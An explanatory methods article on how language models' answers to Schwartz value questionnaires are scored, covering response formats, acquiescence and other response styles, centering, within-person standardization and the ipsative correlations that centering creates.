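# Scoring language models on value questionnaires: centering, agreement bias and response format

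## Schwartz's values, the questionnaires that measure them, and how models fill them in

A value questionnaire measures what people consider important in life, such as freedom, safety, success or the welfare of others. Psychologists have used these questionnaires for decades, and in the 2020s researchers began giving them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers want to describe a model's values, some want to check whether they have moved a model toward a chosen set of values, and some use human answers as the target. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for example, draws its targets from questionnaires that 959 Americans filled in. All of this work represents values as numerical scores, which depend on how the respondent uses the rating scale as well as on what the respondent cares about.

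### Ten values, nineteen values and the circle

Much of the research uses the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz defines values as goals that matter to a person across situations and differ in importance. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces them to bodily needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the needs of groups for welfare and survival.

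Schwartz's original theory arranges ten values in a circle, in this order: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by society's standards), power (control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (keeping the customs of one's culture or religion), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which borders on self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, while opposite values conflict. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* gives the example of going to church, which may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Two broad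 oppositions sum up the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism).

Because the circle is a continuum, researchers can divide it into as many values as is useful. The refined theory of 2012 has 19. For example, it divides universalism into concern for justice, care for nature and tolerance, and power into dominance over people and control of resources. It also adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested this version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found the predicted order of all 19 values around the circle.

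Schwartz holds that trade-offs between competing values guide what people do, so a value's importance relative to a person's other values is what predicts their behaviour. This matters for scoring because a respondent who rates every value as important reveals very little about their priorities.

### The instruments

Schwartz built four questionnaires. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists abstract terms, each with a short gloss, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest against those anchors. Adolescents and people with little schooling struggled with the abstract terms, so Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them. The PVQ has a 40-item version, a 21-item version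 and a revised version, the PVQ-RR, with three items for each of the 19 values. The European Social Survey (ESS), a cross-national survey run every two years, used the 21-item version under the name Human Values Scale from its first round to its eleventh.

The ESS replaced its earlier Human Values Scale for Round 12 (2025-26). Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. It has 20 items, with shorter, gender-neutral portraits and the same response options as before. They warn that its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones, which matters when comparing a model's answers with ESS data from different rounds.

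| Instrument | Items | Values | How it covers hedonism | Response scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | 10 | The term "pleasure", with a gloss | −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance) |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 10 | "He really wants to enjoy life", plus a second sentence | 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 10 | "Having a good time is important to her", plus a second sentence | The same six steps; the ESS numbers them from the other end |
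| PVQ-RR | 57 | 19 | "It is important to her to have a good time" | 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) |
| New Human Values Scale | 20 | 10 or 19 | "It is important to this person to enjoy life's pleasures" | The same six options as the PVQ-21 |

A respondent's raw score for a value is the average of their ratings on the items for that value. Raw scores from shorter scales are less precise. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items for one value correlate with each other (1 is the maximum), averages .57 for the shorter PVQ-21 and .77 for the PVQ-RR when both measure the ten values.

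The response scales have more favourable options than unfavourable ones. On the PVQ-RR, 1 and 2 mean "not like me at all" and "not like me", while 3 to 6 mean "a little like me", "moderately like me", "like me" and "very much like me". Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so the scale needs finer distinctions on the favourable side. Because the arithmetic middle, 3.5, falls between "a little like me" and "moderately like me", a respondent who picked numbers at random would appear mildly in favour of every value.

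Each portrait also describes somebody who holds the value in question. GESIS, a German social science institute, prints every item in its documentation of the 21-item scale, and none describes a person who finds wealth unimportant or does not care about tradition. Personality inventories usually do contain such reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait.

ESS data need an extra step before scoring. GESIS recommends subtracting each rating from 7, because 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all" in the ESS. Without this step, the values a respondent identifies with most get the lowest scores. The PVQ-RR scale runs the other way, so a model that answers 5 to every portrait is choosing "like me" on the PVQ-RR but "not like me" on the ESS form.

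### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Researchers who give a questionnaire to a language model have to make several choices that are already settled when a person answers on paper or to an interviewer, and published studies have made them differently.

Studies differ in how much of the questionnaire the model sees at once. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, placed all 57 PVQ-RR items in a single prompt. *STONIC* (2026) presents one PVQ-40 portrait at a time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) asks World Values Survey items one after another within one conversation and counts each conversation as one respondent. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, compared all three arrangements by having ten models answer for 7,530 participants in an American election survey, on 16 questions about how warmly each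 participant felt toward various groups. With the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, asking all the questions at once reproduced the spread of answers within subgroups about 8 percent better than asking each question separately, though accuracy for individual people hardly changed. Some small models did better with separate questions.

These were not value items, so the 8 percent may not apply to value questionnaires. Whether items share a context still matters for value scores. When each item has a fresh context, earlier ratings can't influence later ones, and the researcher assembles the "respondent" afterwards from separate calls. In a shared context, the model's earlier ratings are part of its input, so a run of 5s may well make further 5s more likely.

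Another decision is what to count as the answer. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher can let the model write a number, either by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling, with a "temperature" setting that controls how much chance enters). Or the researcher can skip the writing and use the probabilities themselves. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) takes the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the weighted mean:

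rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 6·p(6)

If 4, 5 and 6 have probabilities of .2, .5 and .3, greedy decoding yields 5 and the weighted mean is 5.1. The study also discarded any rating for which less than .20 of the total probability fell on digits.

Written and probability-weighted ratings usually agree fairly well. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), their correlation ranged from .77 to .99, depending on the model and the question. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that greedy answers on a scale from 0 to 9 bunched on a few numbers, while weighted means spread about as widely as sampled answers. A change too slight to alter the most probable digit therefore shifts the weighted mean but not the greedy answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) had a different purpose, imitating human survey answers, and got better results by restricting the model to writing one of the offered options than by reading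 first-token probabilities.

Then there is the question of who is answering. Rozen and colleagues used a basic prompt, which simply asks how much each described person "is like you", and four prompts that add an identity:

- a value the respondent emphasises, such as "obeying all rules and laws"
- an age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character sketch of two or three sentences that the model had written itself
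- a title and surname

They ran each prompt 300 times. Without a persona, almost all variation between runs comes from random sampling and from whether the questionnaire is the male or female form.

The phrase "like you" also has no clear meaning for a model without a persona. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-40 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 and kept their remarks. In response to a portrait of someone who wants to impress others, DeepSeek wrote that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini wrote that developers and users do evaluate its performance, and chose "a little like me". Part of the difference between their ratings comes from how each interpreted the question.

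Last, the options can run from low to high or from high to low. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) keeps the ESS order, with 1 for "very much like me". Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, present the scale in both directions and average the results, because the order can affect the answers. Kreutner and colleagues report from earlier work that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Averaging offsets this kind of position bias but not a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency picks the labels that express agreement wherever they appear.

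### Response styles

A response style is a habit of using the rating scale in a certain way regardless of the item's content. The table shows an invented respondent's ratings of six portraits on a scale from 1 to 6, first with no response style and then with five different ones.

| | Caring for close people | Equality | Tradition | Good time | Success | Being in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
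| No habit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Directional response bias (low end) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extreme responding | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint responding | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Socially desirable responding | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an item regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Krosnick that the effect in people is around 10 percent. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use the broader term "directional response bias" for a pull toward either end of the scale. Acquiescence is the pull toward the upper end.

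Extreme responding is a preference for the endpoints of a scale. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* measures it as the share of 16 unrelated statements that a person answers with a 1 or a 6. Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle category, but a six-point scale doesn't have one, as *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* points out. On the PVQ, midpoint responding would have to appear as a run of 3s and 4s, which count as mild agreement because the labels are lopsided.

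Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes a good impression. It depends on what the item says, so it is not strictly a response style, and it can look exactly like sincere priorities. Schwartz cites Finnish and Israeli studies in which people's tendency to respond this way was unrelated to how important they said their values were. Models may differ. Song and colleagues found that a model can recognise from a questionnaire item's wording which value it measures and answer in the approved way. When they rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, ratings of items for the same value became less consistent.

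Acquiescence is hard to detect on a value questionnaire, and a little algebra from Meyer and colleagues shows why. Let θ be the respondent's true position on the scale, b the bias and m the middle of the scale. Leaving out random error:

ordinary item: rating = θ + b

reverse-keyed item: rating = 2m − θ + b

On a five-point anxiety scale (midpoint m = 3), a respondent with a true level of θ = 4 and an agreement bias of b = 1 rates "I worry about things" 5 and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool" 3. The two kinds of item give two equations, so we can solve for both unknowns. Half the difference between the ratings, plus the midpoint, gives θ = 4, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives b = 1. Value portraits have no reverse-keyed items, so a 5 on benevolence may come from a respondent at 5 with no bias or from one at 4 who agrees too readily. The opposite value on the circle can't replace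 a reversed item, because someone may sincerely care a good deal about both power and universalism even though the two conflict in action.

Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality inventory, and that inventory's reverse-keyed items made this detectable. Segerer's results contain a milder pattern that is harder to interpret. Of the three models, ChatGPT gave the highest average ratings on self-transcendence, self-enhancement, openness and conservation, which are both sides of both oppositions in the circle. The averages alone cannot show whether it endorsed everything more strongly or used higher numbers for the same degree of endorsement.

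In the extreme case, a model rates all 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR with a 5. Its raw score is then 5 on all 19 values, including benevolence, dominance over people, tradition and stimulation. A researcher who looks at any one score would conclude that the model holds that value strongly, but the ratings don't place any value above another.

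## What centering removes from a score and what it leaves

Schwartz's scoring instructions deal with the flat run of 5s by subtracting the respondent's own average rating from each raw score. A respondent who gives every portrait a 5 then scores zero on all 19 values, which fairly reflects that they put no value above the others. But the subtraction can also discard real information, and it leaves some distortions in place.

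### The procedure

For the PVQ-21, scoring takes four steps:

1. If the data come from the ESS, reverse the ratings by subtracting each from 7.
2. Compute the raw score for each value. Three items measure universalism (equal opportunities, listening to people who are different, care for nature), and two measure each of the other nine values.
3. Average the ratings on all 21 items. This is the mean rating, or MRAT in Schwartz's instructions.
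4. Subtract the mean rating from each raw score:

centered score = raw score − mean rating

Suppose a respondent rates the three universalism portraits 6, 5 and 4, for a raw score of 5. If their mean rating is 3.8, their centered score is +1.2, and universalism is one of their priorities. If their mean rating is 5.2, the same three answers give −0.2, and they rate universalism slightly below their average item.

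Schwartz proposed centering because people use the scale differently. Some rate most values as highly important, others stay in the middle, and others rate only a few values highly. Subtracting the mean rating from each item and then averaging the items gives the same score as averaging first and then subtracting. Likewise, when a model fills in the questionnaire many times, centering each run and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the runs and then centering, as long as no answers are missing.

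Missing answers can shift centered scores, and models sometimes refuse to answer. Corbelli (2024), in *Computing Personal Values Scores*, provides an R package that centers by default. Rudnev (2024), in *R/ess_values.R*, provides a similar function for ESS data. By default, both average only the items the respondent answered, though Rudnev's function discards anyone who skipped more than six of the 21. If a model refuses the two power portraits, which it would have rated low, its mean rating goes up and all its other centered scores go down.

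Rudnev's function, as published in November 2024, also contains an error. The line that reverses the ESS ratings turns a 5 ("not like me") into a 3 instead of a 2, so "not like me" and "a little like me" get the same score. One such answer on a two-item value raises that value's raw score by 0.5 but the mean rating by only 0.05, so centering removes little of the error.

### An average over items or over values

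Schwartz takes the respondent's average over items. A researcher who has already computed the ten raw scores might average those instead, and the two averages differ when some values have more items than others.

Take an invented respondent with these raw scores: benevolence 5, universalism 5, self-direction 4.5, security 4, conformity 3.5, achievement 3.5, hedonism 3.5, stimulation 3, tradition 3 and power 2. The ten scores average 3.7. On the PVQ-21, however, universalism has an extra item, and the average over items is 79/21, or 3.76. In general, for the PVQ-21:

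average over items = average over values + (universalism − average over values) / 21

The gap is at most 0.21 points, which is negligible for most purposes. It reaches that maximum when a respondent gives universalism a 6 and everything else a 1, or the reverse.

It can be larger on other instruments. The SVS scores universalism from eight items but hedonism and stimulation from three each, so the same ten raw scores would average 3.87 over items. Only 46 of its 57 items count toward the ten value scores, so a mean rating over the whole scale, which Schwartz recommends, also depends on 11 items that appear in none of the scores. The new Human Values Scale that Sommer and colleagues describe is also uneven, with three items for universalism and one each for stimulation and hedonism. It also has separate items for face and humility, which have no counterpart among the original ten values.

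The two averages are equal when every value has the same number of items. This is true of the PVQ-RR when it is scored for 19 values, but not when it is scored for ten, because universalism then has nine items and hedonism three. The University of Texas' *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* presents a 20-item form with two items per value and a 10-item form with one, so the two averages are equal for both forms. The examples below assume two items per value, so the respondent's mean rating is 3.7.

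### What cancels

A simple model of a rating shows what the subtraction does. Let v be how important a value really is to the respondent, s a constant shift that the respondent adds to every rating, and e the random noise that remains after averaging the items. For value number j:

raw score = vⱼ + s + eⱼ

Averaging over all the values, and writing v̄ and ē for the averages of v and e, gives:

mean rating = v̄ + s + ē

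Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

centered score = (vⱼ − v̄) + (eⱼ − ē)

The shift s has cancelled, which was the purpose. But v̄, the respondent's true average importance, has cancelled along with it.

No formula could keep v̄ and remove only s, because adding any number d to every vⱼ and subtracting it from s leaves all the ratings unchanged. The invented respondent's ratings could come from values of 5, 5, 4.5 and so on with no shift, or from values one point lower with a point added to every answer. More portraits or more runs reduce the noise but not this ambiguity, because value questionnaires lack the reverse-keyed items that would resolve it.

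Centering therefore assumes that v̄ is the same for everybody. He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues (2014), in *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys*, summarise the reasoning behind Schwartz's instructions: people can differ in which values they prefer, but one person can't have more values than another. If so, any difference in mean ratings comes from how people use the scale, and subtracting the mean removes no real difference in their values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reject the assumption, arguing that some people may be more guided by values in general than others.

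Centering spreads noise in a single rating across all the value scores instead of removing it. If a respondent accidentally rates one power item a point too high, the raw score for power rises by 0.5 and the mean rating by 0.05. The centered score for power is then 0.45 too high, and the other nine are each 0.05 too low, even though the respondent answered those items correctly. A real change in a single value spreads in the same way.

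### A shift, a ceiling, a stretch and a flat answer

Real response styles need not add the same amount to every rating. The table shows the invented respondent's scores before and after four distortions. Each cell has the raw score, then the centered score.

| | Original | Everything +1 | Everything +2, capped at 6 | Stretched by 1.5 around the mean | All 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 / +1.3 | 6 / +1.3 | 6 / +0.55 | 5.65 / +1.95 | 5 / 0 |
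| Universalism | 5 / +1.3 | 6 / +1.3 | 6 / +0.55 | 5.65 / +1.95 | 5 / 0 |
| Self-direction | 4.5 / +0.8 | 5.5 / +0.8 | 6 / +0.55 | 4.9 / +1.2 | 5 / 0 |
| Security | 4 / +0.3 | 5 / +0.3 | 6 / +0.55 | 4.15 / +0.45 | 5 / 0 |
| Conformity | 3.5 / −0.2 | 4.5 / −0.2 | 5.5 / +0.05 | 3.4 / −0.3 | 5 / 0 |
| Achievement | 3.5 / −0.2 | 4.5 / −0.2 | 5.5 / +0.05 | 3.4 / −0.3 | 5 / 0 |
| Hedonism | 3.5 / −0.2 | 4.5 / −0.2 | 5.5 / +0.05 | 3.4 / −0.3 | 5 / 0 |
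| Stimulation | 3 / −0.7 | 4 / −0.7 | 5 / −0.45 | 2.65 / −1.05 | 5 / 0 |
| Tradition | 3 / −0.7 | 4 / −0.7 | 5 / −0.45 | 2.65 / −1.05 | 5 / 0 |
| Power | 2 / −1.7 | 3 / −1.7 | 4 / −1.45 | 1.15 / −2.55 | 5 / 0 |
| Mean rating | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.45 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.35 | 0 |

Adding one point to every answer changes all ten raw scores but leaves the centered scores the same. Centering corrects only this one of the four distortions.

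Adding two points would raise benevolence and universalism to 7 and self-direction to 6.5, but the scale stops at 6, so all three are recorded as 6. Security also reaches 6 and now ties with benevolence, which was originally a full point higher. Because the top scores couldn't rise by the full two points, the mean rating rises by only 1.75. The scale's limit therefore raises security's centered score from +0.3 to +0.55 and lowers benevolence's from +1.3 to +0.55, as if the respondent had come to care more about security and less about benevolence. No later calculation can recover the original order, since the ratings no longer contain it. Counting the ratings at 6 would at least reveal the problem, which the centered scores alone don't show.

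Stretching leaves the mean rating at 3.7, so centering subtracts the same number as before and does not remove the exaggeration. Benevolence goes from +1.3 to +1.95 and power from −1.7 to −2.55. The values keep their order, but the respondent seems to have much stronger priorities. Extreme responding has roughly this effect, though on a real scale the ratings soon reach the highest and lowest options.

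The flat answer gives ten zeros after centering, and would do so if every rating were a 2 instead of a 5. A respondent who holds all ten values equally gets the same zeros as a model that repeats one number regardless of the question.

Socially desirable responding isn't in the table, but the previous section's example shows that centering does little to remove it. The six ratings average 3.5 both for the respondent with no habit and for the one who answered to make a good impression, so centering subtracts 3.5 from each set and the gap between them doesn't change. Survey data are consistent with this. In a large cross-cultural data set from the SVS, He and colleagues found that standardizing the scores had some effect on their correlations with acquiescence but only a limited effect on their correlations with social desirability.

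### Dividing by the respondent's standard deviation

There is a stronger correction for stretching. After subtracting the mean rating, the researcher divides by the standard deviation of the same respondent's scores, which measures how widely they spread around their mean:

standardized score = (raw score − mean rating) / respondent's standard deviation

He and colleagues distinguish these z scores from deviation scores, which are the same as centered scores. They also note that researchers may standardize within a person, a group or a whole culture. For studies of countries, Schwartz instructs researchers to correct each country's scores by the difference between its mean and the mean of all countries.

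In the example, the original standard deviation is 0.9 and the stretched one is 1.35. Standardizing removes the stretch, so benevolence is 1.3/0.9 = 1.44 in the first case and 1.95/1.35 = 1.44 in the second. The other nine values match too.

It doesn't remove the ceiling effect. The top four values still tie, now at 0.90, and power drops from −1.89 to −2.38. For the flat answer, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Software may then report a missing value, and a researcher who drops missing values would unknowingly exclude the respondents whose answers most need a second look.

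Nearly flat answers are worse in a way, because the formula does return a number. Suppose a model answers 5 to all 20 items of the short form except one power item, which it rates 4. Its raw score for power is 4.5 and its mean rating is 4.95, so its centered score for power is −0.45. The standard deviation is only 0.15, so the standardized score is −3. A one-point difference on a single item has therefore produced a stronger apparent rejection of power than the −1.89 of the invented respondent, who consistently rated power at 2.

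Schwartz objected to standardizing within persons because it multiplies the effects of error in individual answers. He also considered the spread of a person's ratings informative, because it reflects how sharply the person distinguishes among values. If that is right, standardizing removes a real difference between someone with strong priorities and someone with weak ones. It is unclear whether this holds for language models, and a model's spread may depend more on how it handles a six-point scale. Reporting the standard deviation next to the centered scores lets readers interpret the spread themselves.

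### Scores that sum to zero

The ten centered scores in each column of the table add up to zero. They have to, because the deviations of any set of numbers from their own mean cancel out. Psychologists call scores of this kind ipsative, meaning that they place a value relative to the same respondent's other values and add up to a constant. Rankings are ipsative as well: the ranks from 1 to 10 always add up to 55. (On the PVQ-21 with Schwartz's average over items, the sum is zero only if universalism counts three times and each other value twice.)

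The constraint has consequences for correlations. Suppose that k centered scores all vary equally across respondents, with variance σ². Their total is zero for everybody, so the total has no variance. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Writing c for the average covariance:

kσ² + k(k − 1)c = 0

so c = −σ²/(k − 1). Dividing by σ² turns the covariance into a correlation:

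average correlation = −1/(k − 1)

This correlation is −.11 for ten values and −.06 for 19. For the four broad groups of values, it is −.33 if the researcher centers them on their own mean. With two scores it would be −1, because each is the other with its sign changed. In practice the scores vary unequally. In ESS data from 2012, for which GESIS publishes norms, the standard deviations of the ten centered scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, so −.11 is an approximation there.

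Centering can make scores correlate negatively regardless of what the respondents value. Ten uncorrelated raw scores with equal variance would all correlate at −.11 with each other after centering. A correlation of −.11 between power and benevolence is therefore no evidence that the two conflict, even if it differs significantly from zero.

Raw scores usually have the opposite problem of correlating positively with one another. In the same 2012 ESS data, with 54,673 respondents, Borg and Bardi found that 98 percent of the correlations among the ten raw scores were positive, averaging .27. Even values from opposite sides of the circle tended to rise together. Centering lowers the average correlation to about −.11, whether the shared part of the scores comes from response style or from sincere differences in how much people care.

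A similar constraint applies to correlations with anything outside the questionnaire. Let y be some other measurement, such as optimism. Then:

covariance of centered score with y = covariance of raw score with y − covariance of mean rating with y

Centering subtracts the same amount from each of a person's ten value scores, and the centered scores sum to zero. If people with high mean ratings also score high on another variable, y, centering weakens the positive correlations between values and y, turns some of them negative, and strengthens the negative ones.

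Centering can change the sign of a correlation, as Borg and Bardi's results for the statement "In general I feel very positive about myself" show. All ten raw scores correlated positively with agreement, from .04 for tradition to .23 for self-direction. After centering, only self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and achievement still correlated positively, and the other six values correlated negatively. Universalism went from .13 to −.07. Both correlations are correct. Compared with other people, those who felt good about themselves tended to rate universalism higher in raw terms but lower relative to their other values.

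For the same reason, centered scores can't show that one respondent cares more about everything. In the table, the original respondent and the one who added a point to each rating have identical centered scores. If the second really is more committed to all ten values, centering has removed that difference, because it appeared only in the mean rating. Likewise, centered scores can show that one model puts security further above its own average than another does, but not that it cares more about security in absolute terms. It therefore makes sense to publish the mean rating with the centered scores, so that readers can reconstruct the raw ones.

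### Using the mean rating as a covariate

Schwartz described another correction in 2003, which was then the most common one. The researcher leaves the raw scores alone and enters each respondent's mean rating as a covariate, an extra variable whose influence the statistical analysis removes. In effect, the analysis first estimates how much the raw score for a value tends to rise when the mean rating rises by one point, and then subtracts that much:

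adjusted score = raw score − b × mean rating

Centering is the special case in which the slope b is 1 for every value. The covariate method estimates a separate b for each value from the sample. If all ten values have the same number of items, their slopes average exactly 1, but individual slopes can differ. Benevolence could plausibly have a slope below 1. If nearly everyone rates it close to the ceiling, a person whose mean rating is one point above average may rate benevolence only 0.6 points above average. Centering would subtract the full point and make people with high mean ratings look less benevolent than they are.

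Borg and Bardi's data contain signs of this. They correlated the ten values with eight measures, including health, religiousness and how often people met friends, using raw scores, centered scores and scores with the mean rating removed as a covariate. All eight measures correlated positively with the mean rating. For every measure, the correlations for benevolence and universalism were higher with the covariate method than with centering, and the correlation for achievement was lower, as expected if b is below 1 for the first two and above 1 for achievement. The differences were small, at most .06. For surveys of people, then, using either method instead of raw scores seems to matter much more than which of the two is used.

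Centering works on a single completed questionnaire, whereas the covariate method needs a sample of respondents with different mean ratings to estimate b. Repeated runs of one language model without a persona are a poor substitute for such a sample, because most of the variation between them is sampling noise, and b would describe that noise. A study of dozens of models or many simulated people could use either method.

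Neither correction suits every analysis. GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing the priorities of individuals or groups and for correlating a value with another variable. It recommends raw scores in these cases:

- factor analysis and multidimensional scaling, which look for structure in the correlations among values
- checks of internal reliability, such as Cronbach's alpha
- regressions that use several values at once as predictors

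GESIS's reason is that these analyses already correct for scale use. In a regression, the coefficient for one value describes how the outcome changes when that value rises and the other predictors stay the same, which is already a relative comparison. Entering all ten centered scores would also leave the coefficients without a unique solution, because any one score can be calculated from the other nine. The PVQ-RR manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), likewise separates the analyses that call for centering from those that don't.

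The choice between raw and centered scores does little harm in multidimensional scaling. Researchers use this method to test for Schwartz's circle. It draws each value as a point and places strongly correlated values close together. Borg and Bardi ran it on six samples from Britain, the United States, Iran and the ESS countries, and the circle appeared with both raw and centered scores. When they forced the points onto a perfect circle, centered scores fitted better in all six samples. In the ESS data, centering reduced the misfit from .101 to .045, on an index where 0 is perfect. A researcher testing whether a model's answers form the circle can thus start from raw scores, as GESIS advises, but would need centered scores to compare the model's priorities with those of a human population.

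## Surveys of people: is a high average rating a habit or a fact about values?

Some people rate nearly every value higher than other people do. Centering removes this difference, which is useful if these people merely use the scale differently but loses information if they care more about values in general. Psychologists were arguing about which explanation is right long before anyone gave a language model a value questionnaire. They can also compare a person's value ratings with other things the person reports, such as their health or how often they attend religious services.

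### Schwartz's case for relative importance

Schwartz's main argument for centering is that trade-offs between values guide what people do. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* gives the example of a boss who makes an unreasonable request. An employee who complies acts on conformity and security, while one who refuses acts on self-direction. Knowing that an employee rates self-direction highly doesn't help much in predicting what they will do if they rate conformity higher still.

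Schwartz therefore expects religiosity to correlate most positively with tradition and most negatively with hedonism, with the correlations falling steadily from one to the other in both directions around the circle of values. The centered scores in the ESS data that Borg and Bardi analysed fit this prediction. In one direction, the correlations go from .30 for tradition through conformity (.12), security (.11), power and achievement (both −.04) to hedonism (−.18). In the other, they pass through benevolence (.02), universalism (.01), self-direction (−.13) and stimulation (−.14). The raw scores show the same trade-off pattern without centering, falling from .33 to −.10, though most of the correlations are slightly higher.

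The overall level of a person's ratings may still be meaningful despite this pattern. Suppose two employees have the same centered scores, and both rate self-direction one point above conformity. The first rates them 6 and 5, the second 3 and 2. Going by centered scores, we would predict that both will refuse their boss's request, but the second employee may not care enough about either value to refuse. The relative importance of two values could determine which one takes priority, while the overall level determines how much any value affects what a person does.

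Supporters of centering also cite a meta-analysis in which correcting for scale use gave stronger and more meaningful results. I would not put much weight on the strength of the results alone, given how centering works.

Borg and Bardi discuss a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which the correlation between valuing power and agreeableness, a personality trait, was −.57 with centered scores and −.25 with raw ones. Part of the difference arises because centering lowers correlations. The two figures also come from different sets of people, since each study used only one kind of score.

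### When centering makes scores more accurate

In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, Rudnev (2021) examined the opposite risk, that of leaving scores uncentered. ("Ipsatization" is the general term for corrections such as centering.) Rudnev reviewed the arguments and ran a simulation, which makes it possible to compare each method's scores with the true ones. When the data contained a common factor, something that affects a person's ratings of all values, centering gave more accurate scores unless the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated.

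In Rudnev's (2020) preprint, centering tended to increase bias when the values correlated positively with each other or with the common factor. Uncentered scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot compared with the values, and when the values correlated negatively with each other.

The simple model of a rating from the previous section helps explain most of this. Leave out random noise, so that a raw score is the true importance vⱼ plus the respondent's constant shift s. As measures of vⱼ, the two kinds of score go wrong in different ways:

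error of raw score = s

error of centered score = −v̄

Centering is therefore more accurate when people differ less in v̄, their true average importance, than in s. For k values that each have variance σ² and correlate at ρ on average:

variance of v̄ = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With ten uncorrelated values, the variance of v̄ is only a tenth of σ², so even a modest response style makes centering worthwhile. If the values correlate at ρ = .27, the variance of v̄ is about a third of σ², and centering discards much more. At ρ = −.11, the variance is zero and centering makes no error. This case corresponds to Schwartz's assumption that one person can't have more values than another.

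We can't tell from the ESS data which case applies. If we treat the ten raw scores as equally variable, with a variance of 1 and their average correlation of .27, the mean rating has a variance of (1 + 9 × .27)/10 = .34. This variance comes from both v̄ and s, and we can't work out how much comes from each using the value ratings alone. If v̄ and s are unrelated, centering improves accuracy when s accounts for more than half of the variance.

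All of this assumes that the goal is to measure vⱼ, the absolute importance of a value. A researcher who only wants its importance relative to the person's other values should center in any case. Rudnev found several accounts of the common factor in the literature, including response style, social desirability and a person's overall level of motivation, but no proof that any one of them fully explains it. Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible and that researchers need an explicit theory of what the common factor is in their own setting.

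### What the mean rating looks like in six samples

Borg and Bardi examined the case for keeping the mean rating, using six samples. Two of these are not independent, because the British residents in the table below are also part of the ESS sample.

The table shows results for the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the ten value scores that captures the most variance between people, and for stress, the misfit index from the previous section (0 is a perfect fit). Stress is given both for maps of the values that could take any shape and for maps that were forced into a perfect circle.

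| Sample | Instrument | People | Variance on first component | Stress, any shape: raw / centered | Stress, perfect circle: raw / centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | SVS | 327 | 46% | .078 / .128 | .195 / .155 |
| British university students | PVQ-40 | 69 | 33% | .074 / .086 | .165 / .106 |
| British residents | PVQ-21 | 2,261 | 32% | .053 / .059 | .082 / .070 |
| American adults | PVQ-40 | 151 | 29% | .039 / .046 | .076 / .059 |
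| Iranian students | PVQ-40 | 75 | 27% | .096 / .139 | .229 / .153 |
| ESS, 29 countries | PVQ-21 | 54,673 | 34% | .038 / .039 | .101 / .045 |

People's mean ratings correlated between .978 and .995 with their scores on the first component, so centering removes almost exactly the largest single difference between people in these data. That doesn't show the difference is meaningful, because the first component will resemble a plain average whenever nearly all the value scores correlate positively, whatever makes them correlate. Schwartz interprets the same component as scale use or acquiescence.

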